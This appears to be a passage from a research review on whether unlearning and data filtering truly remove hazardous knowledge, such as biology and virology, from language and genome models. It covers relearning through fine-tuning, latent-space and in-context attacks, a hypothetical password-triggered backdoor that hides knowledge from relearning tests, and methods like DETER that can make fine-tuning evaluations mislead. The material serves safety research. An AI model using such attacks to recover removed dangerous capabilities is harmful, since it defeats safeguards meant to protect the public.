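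Gradient ascent had ruined the model. Its perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen about a thousandfold, and its general accuracy had collapsed. The model could hardly handle English, so a short attack couldn't restore its knowledge of biology. Models treated with three other methods also regained almost nothing, because those methods had barely changed them and their scores had never fallen.

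TRIAGE distinguishes such cases by measuring how much unlearning has changed the sensitivity of the weights to three kinds of text: the subject the developer wants to remove, neighbouring subjects that should survive, and general text. RMU changed this measure by about 7% on the forget set and 0.2% on general text. For gradient ascent, the figures were about 4% and 15%, so it affected general text, which it should have left alone, more than the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a large change doesn't show that knowledge has gone, because suppression or rerouting could also produce one. In a simpler check of this kind, MCU combined with CIR and MLP Breaking hardly changed the model's general knowledge score or its predictions of ordinary text, so the model's resistance to relearning is not due to collapse.

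Even if a model resists relearning and otherwise works well, it may only have been tested with a weak attack. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, by trying enough different learning rates and lengths of training. Another defence against tampering fails if the attacker trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. This kind of training is widespread and takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and Yoon and colleagues found that it also restored forgotten names faster.

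The split-facts test also has a limitation that tuning would not fix. It can detect hidden knowledge only if undoing the hiding for some facts undoes it for others. If a method hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the rest. The test also doesn't work well for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent pieces.

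In a more extreme hypothetical case, no amount of fine-tuning would recover the answers from a model, but the model would give them to anyone who typed a secret password. A researcher relying only on relearning tests would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

The same worry applies to MCU. Xiao and colleagues attribute its resistance to how slowly training reverses certain changes. This is a reason to expect recovery to take a lot of training, but not to think that the information has been removed from the weights. A method could make a change that is very hard to reverse and still leave the facts recoverable in some other way.

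### What the tests imply for the three views

These results weaken the view that removal makes a model unable, but only for unlearning, since they don't test filtering. The generous version of the view, which includes successfully unlearned models, may be right in principle, but gradient difference, RMU, ELM and K-FADE don't produce such models when the knowledge comes from pretraining. If the company whose biosecurity score fell from 70% to 27% had used one of these methods, it could not meet the fine-tuning requirement of the inability argument, because brief training on harmless biology papers would probably raise the score back above its 50% threshold. MCU with CIR is a better candidate, but it needs to be tested by people who are trying to break it.

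The restraint view fits most unlearned models because their knowledge comes back without being retaught. A developer who relies on RMU or K-FADE should therefore defend it as a control measure and assume that it stops working once someone else can train the model. But the evidence supports this view only for methods that leave the knowledge in place. The distilled networks that Kodama and colleagues tested behave quite differently, as do those of Lee and colleagues.

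These results all fit the view that inability depends on conditions and effort. K-FADE holds up fairly well against training on encyclopedia articles but not against training on biology papers, and calling the model simply "able" or "unable" would leave out that difference. For most unlearned models, though, relearning takes so little effort that this view leads to the same decisions as the restraint view. Training on encyclopedia articles is enough to undo RMU, even without text on the dangerous subject.

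## Fine-tuning tests on models that never saw the data

If an unlearned model regains a subject after a little training on something else, the knowledge must have stayed in its weights. A model that never trained on the subject should have nothing to regain, so fine-tuning it mainly shows how much training it needs to learn the subject. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because no later user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. This is true almost by definition, but real filters let some unwanted text through, and a model that never learned a subject may still learn it quickly.

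### What the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of suspicious terms by having a language model pick out key terms from the 24,453 documents in the biology forget set that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. They later fine-tuned their filtered models on the same documents. This was a fairly demanding attack because it trained the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed.

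Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of more specialised and instructive material. The stronger filter discarded every flagged document from both parts, including 9.36% of the documents in the specialised material. The weaker filter did the same with the web text, but used the classifier on the specialised material and discarded 4.96% of the documents there.

Such thorough filtering also removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Losing the harmless text didn't noticeably lower the filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests miss.

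Before any tampering, the filtered models did about as well as guessing on the fill-in-the-answer version of the biology test, which scores each possible answer separately. However, the filter had fairly little knowledge to keep out. To save compute, the team trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the public WMDP biosecurity questions, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The results may therefore not apply to a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

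### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team ran the adversarial fine-tuning four times on each model, for about 10,000 steps each time, and averaged the results. Two of the runs adjusted all the weights, and the other two trained only a small set of added weights. Earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps.

The team ran the same attacks on circuit-broken models. Before tampering, these models scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice biology questions, so a developer who tested only at that stage might have preferred circuit breaking. After fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models scored higher than the filtered ones. The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much adversarial training as the best existing defences applied after pretraining.

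The harmless fine-tuning described earlier suggests why. Training on encyclopedia articles alone restored the circuit-broken models' biology scores, so those models already had at least some of the knowledge they appeared to gain under attack. Any gains in the filtered models came only from training on text about biology.

That doesn't quite prove that the biology papers taught the filtered models everything. The unlearning method K-FADE also held up fairly well against fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles but not on harmless biology papers, so text on a related subject can sometimes uncover knowledge that general text doesn't. A split-facts test would be a more direct check, fine-tuning a filtered model on some facts and then testing it on unrelated ones. Still, the simpler explanation for the filtered models' ignorance is that most of the relevant text was never in their training data.

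A higher score after fine-tuning also doesn't always mean that the model has learned more facts. The team tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false biology. They had another language model rewrite the forget set with both subtle and glaring errors, then mixed the results into the specialised training material. This seemed to slow later learning slightly, but fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their biology scores. False documents can't teach true answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better. Some of the improvement under the real attack may have the same cause, in which case the scores overstate how much the filtered models learned.

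### The exception on multiple-choice questions

The filtered models resisted all but one of the attacks better than the other models did. The exception was a latent-space attack, which leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activity while it processes a question. The team used 32 set-aside questions to find an alteration that made the model answer correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, where the model sees all the answer options together, but not on the fill-in-the-answer test.

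If the alteration had uncovered hidden knowledge of biology, it should have helped on both tests. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that it instead taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This seems likely, because one alteration fitted to 32 questions could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others. But the fill-in-the-answer test is harder, and a model with only vague knowledge of the subject might choose the right answer when shown all four options but not when each is scored alone. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack, which suggests that developers can combine the two methods.

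### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard a cookery page that mentions salmonella or keep its medical sentence. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by labelling individual tokens. They used a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into features, and kept 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. Labelling the whole training collection this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels.

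To compare token filtering with document filtering, researchers trained models with 521 million weights on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

Their main measure of ignorance is the compute slowdown:

slowdown = C ÷ C′

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C′ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. They estimated C′ from unfiltered models of different sizes. A slowdown of 1 would mean the filter had no effect. For the largest models, the results given earlier correspond to slowdowns of about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token filtering with placeholders.

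Both figures rose steadily as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Later experiments with a similar measure suggest this is partly because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models also learn facts specific to a subject, which a filtered model can't get from text about other subjects.

The models' answers are consistent with real ignorance. Rathi and Radford asked them medical questions that people often type into search engines. Another language model graded the answers and judged the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Their answers were also much less coherent and relevant. Some were irrelevant or repeated one word over and over, which is weak evidence of ignorance. Others were mostly coherent but false, which is better evidence. For example, one listed heart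 disease among the possible causes of dry lips.

The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model. They were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that they mainly recognised medical text as unfamiliar. Even this limited recognition is useful for training refusals. After some training to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. A developer can therefore filter a model's training data and also train it to refuse, without either measure interfering with the other.

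A slowdown of 7,000 describes the model before anyone tampers with it, not how much fine-tuning it takes to restore medicine. Someone who has medical text can teach the model directly instead of repeating pretraining. Larger filtered models started further behind the unfiltered model, yet the fine-tuning needed to bring them back to its level was a smaller share of pretraining. That share shrank even faster for models unlearned with RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning widened with scale.

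### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering fails when the labels are wrong, because the model learns from every document the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking (SGTM), which lets the model train on the unwanted text but controls which weights that text can change. SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and text labelled as about that subject can change only the reserved weights. SGTM switches those weights off while the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text in neither group trains the whole network. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

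Researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia with the biology content removed, which had made up 3.7% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
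| Filtered, biology articles removed | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered, medicine, chemistry and environment also removed | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

With the stricter filter as the never-trained baseline, RMU has savings of about 86% and SGTM has none. By this measure, the SGTM model, which trained on the biology articles and then lost part of its network, retains no more knowledge of them than a model that never saw them. This counts against defining inability as never having seen the data, although that remains a good rule of thumb.

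SGTM may resist relearning partly because it makes the model slightly worse at everything. The model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of similar general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate later in fine-tuning.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled Spanish text had shaped the reserved part, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the same weights. Leakage into the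 rest of the model was also smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on the subject always trains its module and only sometimes trains the rest of the network. Deleting the module is meant to remove the model's knowledge of the subject. In the main experiment, a model of 800 million weights had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.

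Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as training a new model without the relevant data. The removal also held up about as well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on roughly 500,000 tokens of the missing subject. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after pretraining. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, GRAM removed subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did. The GRAM model predicted the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model predicted them as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through.

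The pattern held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In the largest models, both filtering and GRAM left less of the removed subject behind and resisted fine-tuning better. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in resistance is partly due to the test. They fine-tuned models of every size on the same 500,000 tokens, but the largest model had trained on roughly a hundred times as much text as the smallest, so the attack was relatively weaker on larger models. They expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the missing ability even from filtered models.

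### What to call a model without its module

GRAM makes it hard to classify a model as either unable or restrained. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that a developer could delete the virology module for most customers and keep it for a vetted laboratory. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations. Anthropic worked on the method with the research company AE Studio and has not used it in any of its production models.

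If a developer publishes a copy of the model without the virology module and keeps the module on its own servers, the published copy seems unable in the same sense as a filtered model. Anyone who downloads it has to teach it virology, and the module on the developer's servers doesn't make that any easier.

The developer's own system, however, has the capability if the module sits on the same server and a setting decides whether a customer's question passes through it. The setting is then a restraint. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's contribution up from zero to one restored performance on the subject to the unfiltered model's level without affecting general ability. Anyone who can change the setting, including a thief who has stolen both the model and its modules, can therefore recover the capability with almost no effort.

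The published copy shouldn't count as restrained merely because it can be described as an incomplete model that the developer has disabled. The same researchers tried a simpler method, in which they trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a small set of added weights on each sensitive subject. This method matched filtering about as well as GRAM did. The frozen model is an ordinary filtered model. If keeping an add-on for it made it restrained, then training an add-on could change a filtered model from unable to restrained without changing the model itself.

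So the answer depends on whether "the model" includes the module. A safety case could use an inability argument for the copy without the module, up to the amount of fine-tuning the developer had tested, and a control argument for the module's security. The developer would have to protect the module as carefully as a model with no knowledge removed, because if the module leaked, anyone with the published copy could add the missing subject without any training.

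### Resistance that doesn't come from ignorance

All of these experiments use slow relearning as evidence that the model doesn't know the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show that slow relearning can have another cause. Like Rathi and Radford, they filtered medical documents out of the training data. But after every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them.

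They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results relative to a model whose training data was filtered only by removing medical documents.

| Model size | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |
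| 521 million | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 20.4 times |

General ability fell only slightly, though DETER reduced ability in biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, more than document filtering alone did. The settings changed somewhat for the largest models, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

DETER has savings of about −1,900% when the filtered model is the baseline. It lacks medical knowledge and also learns medicine much more slowly than a model that never saw the documents, a little like a person who never learned Finnish and was also trained to expect the wrong word every time.

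This weakens an inference made throughout the literature, that a model which still fails after heavy tampering probably lacks the ability to do the task. The DETER models probably do know little medicine, because the filter removed most of it. But the twentyfold difference between them and the models that were only filtered comes from the additional training, not from a difference in how much medical text they were allowed to learn from in the ordinary way. In principle, a developer could apply such training to a model that did know the subject, and the model would appear ignorant on the same fine-tuning test.

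DETER therefore has a mixed effect on a safety case. The inability argument requires the system to keep failing after fine-tuning, and DETER helps with that. But the argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out any capability the system has, and DETER undermines this assumption because it is designed to make fine-tuning less effective. The developer would need other evidence that the system lacks the capability, such as a record of what the filter removed and the results of attacks that don't rely on fine-tuning.

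The absolute numbers are much less reassuring than the ratios. After pretraining on around 20 billion tokens, the filtered model with 1.03 billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered one, and even the DETER model needed only 2.1 million. By comparison, the filtered Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology after pretraining on 3.7 billion.

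A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is hardly enough to teach medicine, so the model was probably learning how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and wasn't very familiar with journal articles, so a filtered model could catch up by learning their style. In the Wikipedia experiment, the training and test text both came from Wikipedia, so there was no new style to learn. Roland and colleagues guarded against this problem by including ordinary scientific papers in the general training data.

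Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, which depend less on style. Their longest attacks continued well past the point where the models had matched the unfiltered one on medical papers. In these attacks, the DETER models still did worse on the medical questions than the models with document filtering alone, but by the end they did about as well as the token-filtered models. DETER's advantage over token filtering may therefore matter only against an attacker who stops early.

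### Genome models that recovered what a filter removed

The least favourable results for filtering come from models trained on DNA instead of text. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained to predict the next letter in a genetic sequence. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, from the training data so that the published model would perform poorly on dangerous viruses.

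Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. When they held out one species and trained on others in the same genus, the model took 50 steps and less than an hour on one chip to predict the held-out species about as well as the harmless sequences it had seen in pretraining.

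Training on more distant relatives helped much less. In one virus family, 1,000 steps of training on other genera improved the model's predictions for a held-out genus by about 20%, but they were still worse than its predictions of harmless sequences. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

The researchers also tested whether the model could judge the effects of mutations in viruses, by comparing its rankings with laboratory measurements. The correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. Training a linear probe on the model's internal activity, without fine-tuning, gave nearly the same result, 0.159. The researchers conclude that some of the relevant knowledge was already in the filtered model.

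That conclusion is plausible, but the probe is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The probe was trained on several thousand measured mutations and tested on others from the same laboratory experiments, so some of the knowledge may have come from the probe's own training. The researchers also tried a probe on Llama, a language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's result was 53% better, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama. That is roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's correlation, even though Llama could hardly have had any of the knowledge being tested.

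A smaller study found less recovery. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the training genomes but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on the new ones. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on the new genomes, which was not significantly different statistically from 3.55. Most of the improvement was presumably specific to the training genomes.

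The fine-tuned model did generalise to some extent. When predicting which mutations help an unfamiliar virus escape the immune system, it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original and control models did no better than chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can partly get around data exclusion, which seems about right.

Neither study shows that the recovered abilities are dangerous. Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's predictions remain too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. The protein model that Evo 2 caught up with was not very good at the task either. No unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much ability the filter removed.

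### Whole subjects and particular instances

Filtering works for text but fails for DNA, possibly because it works better when it removes a whole domain of knowledge than when it removes particular instances of something the model otherwise learns. A language model trained on no virology can't work out the findings of virology papers from pages about law and cooking. But viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms they infect, and a model trained on most of life has already learned a good deal about how genes work. On this view, the excluded viruses are more examples of a familiar kind.

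The results for species and genera fit this explanation, since the model could easily fill in a missing species from close relatives but not a missing genus. But they don't test it directly, because Evo 2's developers had excluded all of these viruses from pretraining, and Wei and colleagues varied only which ones the model saw in fine-tuning. A direct test would train several models with narrower and wider filters and compare how much fine-tuning each one needed.

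The Wikipedia experiment did something like this on a small scale. Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental articles along with biology raised the number of tokens needed from 85 million to 92 million, an increase of only 8%. How completely a filter removes a subject may be as important as how broadly it defines it. Removing stray medical words seems to have mattered more in Rathi and Radford's experiments than widening the filter did here, since token filtering did far better than document filtering. OpenAI only reduced the amount of biology in the pretraining data of gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that the model's biology performance was no lower than its general ability would suggest.

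The explanation also risks being too flexible. Viruses that infect eukaryotes are a large category, and one might well have called them a domain before the experiments. If we call a category a domain whenever filtering works and a set of instances whenever it fails, no result could contradict the explanation. To test it, we need an independent measure of how much the remaining data reveals about what is missing.

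How researchers measured recovery may also explain some of the contrast between text and DNA. The genome studies relied partly on how well the model predicts sequences. By the equivalent measure for text, a filtered language model caught up after fine-tuning on medical papers containing about as much text as a novel. *Deep Ignorance* found the strongest resistance on exam questions about particular facts. Whether it was trained on text or DNA, a filtered model may quickly get better at predicting material on a subject but relearn the facts slowly.

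Still, there is decent evidence that filtering can work for factual subjects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also points to emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge in complex domains such as science and engineering. If the explanation is even roughly right, developers face a trade-off. They would like to remove only the most dangerous parts of virology and keep everything that helps people make vaccines, but such a narrow filter leaves the model with closely related knowledge, and a little fine-tuning may then teach it the rest.

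## Knowledge supplied from outside or worked out afresh

A filtered model can get missing knowledge without fine-tuning, from the prompt, a search tool or its own reasoning. Even perfect removal only affects what is in the weights, so it doesn't directly block any of these routes.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest route with an exam that models could take with or without the relevant text. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the forget set and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it.

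When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking often failed, even though the answer was in the prompt. But no model withstood a combined attack, in which the team first fine-tuned it and then gave it the abstract.

We would expect a model that is merely ignorant of a subject to pass an open-book exam on it, just as a person who never learned Finnish can look up the Finnish word for "bread" in a dictionary. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's activity on a subject wherever the information comes from, so the failure looks like suppression, which is consistent with fine-tuning having undone it. Open-book exams are therefore a useful addition to relearning tests. If two models both fail without the text and only one succeeds with it, the one that still fails is probably being restrained,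 provided it can read other texts normally.

The exam is weaker evidence about danger, because its questions only required reading. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model probably adds little for someone who can give it a search tool, since that person could use the tool directly. This is convincing for questions that a non-expert can answer from one abstract, but less so for someone who can't make sense of forty papers, or whose experiment has failed for reasons that none of the papers mention. A model with good general knowledge of biology might help that person a lot, even if it had never seen the papers before, but the open-book exam didn't measure that kind of help.

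A user can also supply examples instead of facts. When the team put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, the filtered models were more resistant than the unfiltered model but less resistant than the circuit-broken ones. Like the latent-space attack, the examples probably helped the models more with the test's format than with biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to use supplied text could benefit developers who keep their weights private. These developers could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The model itself would still lack the knowledge in those papers, and the rule about who may use the database would be a restraint.

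### Describing a concept that a model has lost

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from a description or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this ability undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model does. They use "ununlearning" to mean supplying, through the prompt, knowledge that the model has lost or never had.

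Their illustration is a model that knows a few simple features and some concepts built from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model must still know "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can describe a big striped cat and ask about that. In their notation, with the subject of the request written as x, the result is roughly

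unlearned model(prompt + x) ≈ original model(x)

Even a model that never trained on anything about tigers can reason about big striped cats, so the argument applies to filtering too.

Shumailov and colleagues argue this without reporting experiments. Their bomb example is more alarming than the tiger example but weaker, because the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" and leaves the chemistry, which few people would call removing knowledge of bombs. The argument's importance depends on how much the prompt has to contain. A tiger can be described in one line because the model still has all the knowledge the description relies on. If the model lacks several hundred pages of laboratory results, the prompt has to include them, and a user who can supply them already has the information, though perhaps not the understanding.

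They conclude that a developer must also keep filtering the model's inputs and outputs. They admit that this filtering has limits, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context, and an attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. Another option is to teach the model that some subjects are forbidden, but the developer then has to foresee the harmful uses, and an attacker may learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing. Input and output filters are also of little use for open-weight models, because users can run the models without them.

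### Facts that nobody wrote down

Even if a filter removes every document that states a fact, the remaining documents may contain scattered hints about it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints during training. They gave five large cities labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements of each one's distance and direction from known cities. None of the statements included the five cities' real names, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away.

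The models named the city a label stood for correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about the local food, giving the correct dish an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The inference seems to have happened during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of training it on them and didn't let it reason in writing.

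This is awkward for filtering. A classifier that reads one document at a time can't catch a fact that no single document contains.

But the cities were an easy case, because enough distances determine a location exactly and the models saw about 5,000 statements for each city. The models did poorly at identifying a mixture of two arithmetic functions from unlabelled examples. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, which would take much more complex reasoning. But they also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so their conclusion may not hold for the much stronger models released since. *Out-of-Context Abduction*, a later paper on the same ability, cites evidence that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display. Casper and colleagues still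 list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from the harmless data left after filtering, and how this changes as models grow.

### The price of removing supporting facts

Unlearning targets particular facts and is meant to preserve the facts around them, so it often leaves more than hints of what it removed. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning a fact superficial if the model could still deduce it from facts it retains, and deep if it could not. For example, a model may forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books are siblings but remember that they have the same parents. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for such leaks through several kinds of inference, including chains of implications and different descriptions of the same thing.

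Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the side effects of deep unlearning. They chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, each of which a model could deduce in about 30 ways on average. They compared removing only the chosen facts, removing every supporting fact they could find as well, and removing just enough supporting facts to break each chain of reasoning. In the Weasley example, removing the fact about who Ginny's parents are is enough to break the chain, so the model can keep the fact about Ron's.

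Each option's score could range from 0 (all chains intact) to 1 (all broken). With one common unlearning method on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion weights, removing only the chosen facts scored 0.39. Removing all the supporting facts scored 0.999, but the model gave the same answers as before to only 20% of questions about neighbouring facts, compared with 93% when it lost only the chosen facts. The selective option scored 0.58 and left 84% of those answers unchanged. With plain gradient ascent, removing all the supporting facts lowered the same model's score on a reasoning test to zero.

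The damage depended heavily on the model. On Qwen 3.5, with 27 billion weights, removing all the supporting facts left 61% to 74% of the neighbouring answers unchanged, depending on the method, and hardly affected reasoning. But the selective option became less effective as the list of facts grew, possibly because the search missed more of the chains. Its average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200, and virology contains far more facts than that.

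These scores measure how much of the supporting knowledge remained, not whether the model would make the deduction. Family relations are also unusually easy to deduce. Still, the results suggest one reason why filtering out a whole subject may work better than removing only the dangerous facts. The broader filter also removes many of the facts from which they could be deduced.

### Can a model reinvent what it has lost?

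Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have more opportunity to rebuild missing knowledge. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for such models to include preventing them from reconstructing the information indirectly in their written reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. The model became worse at mathematics and science problems, and sensitive content remained in its written reasoning even when the final answer no longer revealed it. But RMU may simply have left that knowledge in the weights, so this isn't good evidence of reconstruction.

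In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction more directly. They chose 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each one, they trained a model to stop revealing anything about it, rewarding readable answers that didn't disclose it. They then gave the model programming problems whose time limits required the algorithm or one about as fast. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt another copy of it commented on what had gone wrong. The researchers ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each hint level. The table shows the average success rate.

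| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, standard version | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. The models recovered all but one of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rated as easier, but none of the six it rated as hardest. Before unlearning, the two reasoning models could solve almost all of the problems.

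In some of the successes, the model may have remembered the algorithm rather than reinvented it. Rewarding a model for not mentioning an algorithm could easily leave the algorithm in its weights, so Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on reinvention. In a separate experiment without unlearning, they prevented four reasoning models from writing the algorithms' names, and the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The models therefore rely on the name to retrieve what they know, and unlearning may work partly by removing that cue.

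The failures don't show that reinvention is impossible either. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its chance of success on each one is probably below about 2%, assuming the attempts are independent and equally difficult. A chance that small could still be enough for someone who can make and check thousands of attempts. These models are also small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and the best current models reason far better.

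### The entanglement argument

The results bear on a general objection to removing capabilities. A model is useful because it can combine what it knows to solve problems that its training data doesn't solve, and rebuilding missing dangerous knowledge takes the same ability. A developer therefore can't remove the ability to rebuild without making the model much less useful, and removal will achieve less as models get better at reasoning.

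Barez and colleagues make a version of this argument. They describe knowledge as fairly localised, whereas capabilities arise from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, so harmless pieces may together produce something harmful. They also warn that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous result might find another that its developer hadn't thought of. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point, applies the same reasoning to chemistry, arguing that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also understand explosives.

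The experiment with algorithms gives this argument some support. Without hints, the reasoning version of Qwen3 succeeded more than four times as often as the standard version of the same size. The unlearning may not have worked equally well on both versions, but better reasoning is the most likely explanation for such a large gap.

One reply is that reconstruction is much harder than recall. The same experiment supports this, since the reasoning models went from solving nearly everything to succeeding in about a third of trials. Another reply is that reasoning can't supply some of the missing knowledge. For example, one question in the WMDP benchmark is about which mutations researchers observed in a particular animal experiment. The answer can't be worked out from general biology because it depends on what happened in that laboratory. Highly trained chemists still look up reaction conditions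 for the same reason.

These replies work well for some subjects and badly for others. Algorithms are close to the best case for reconstruction, because everything the model needs follows from the problem statement and a computer can check an attempt in seconds. Some hacking is similar, because an attacker can try an idea on a copy of the software and immediately see whether it works. By contrast, growing and testing an organism may take weeks, and a failure often doesn't reveal which step went wrong.

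Even in biology, a capable model may not need to deduce a fact exactly if it can narrow down the possibilities, as the fine-tuned Evo 2 did for virus species it had never seen. So the rule that experimental facts can't be deduced works well for today's filtered language models but may become less reliable as models get better at predicting experiments.

The entanglement argument therefore seems right about general reasoning but too pessimistic about facts. It assumes that a clever enough model could always work out the missing knowledge, which isn't true of much of laboratory science.

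### Which capabilities removal can reach

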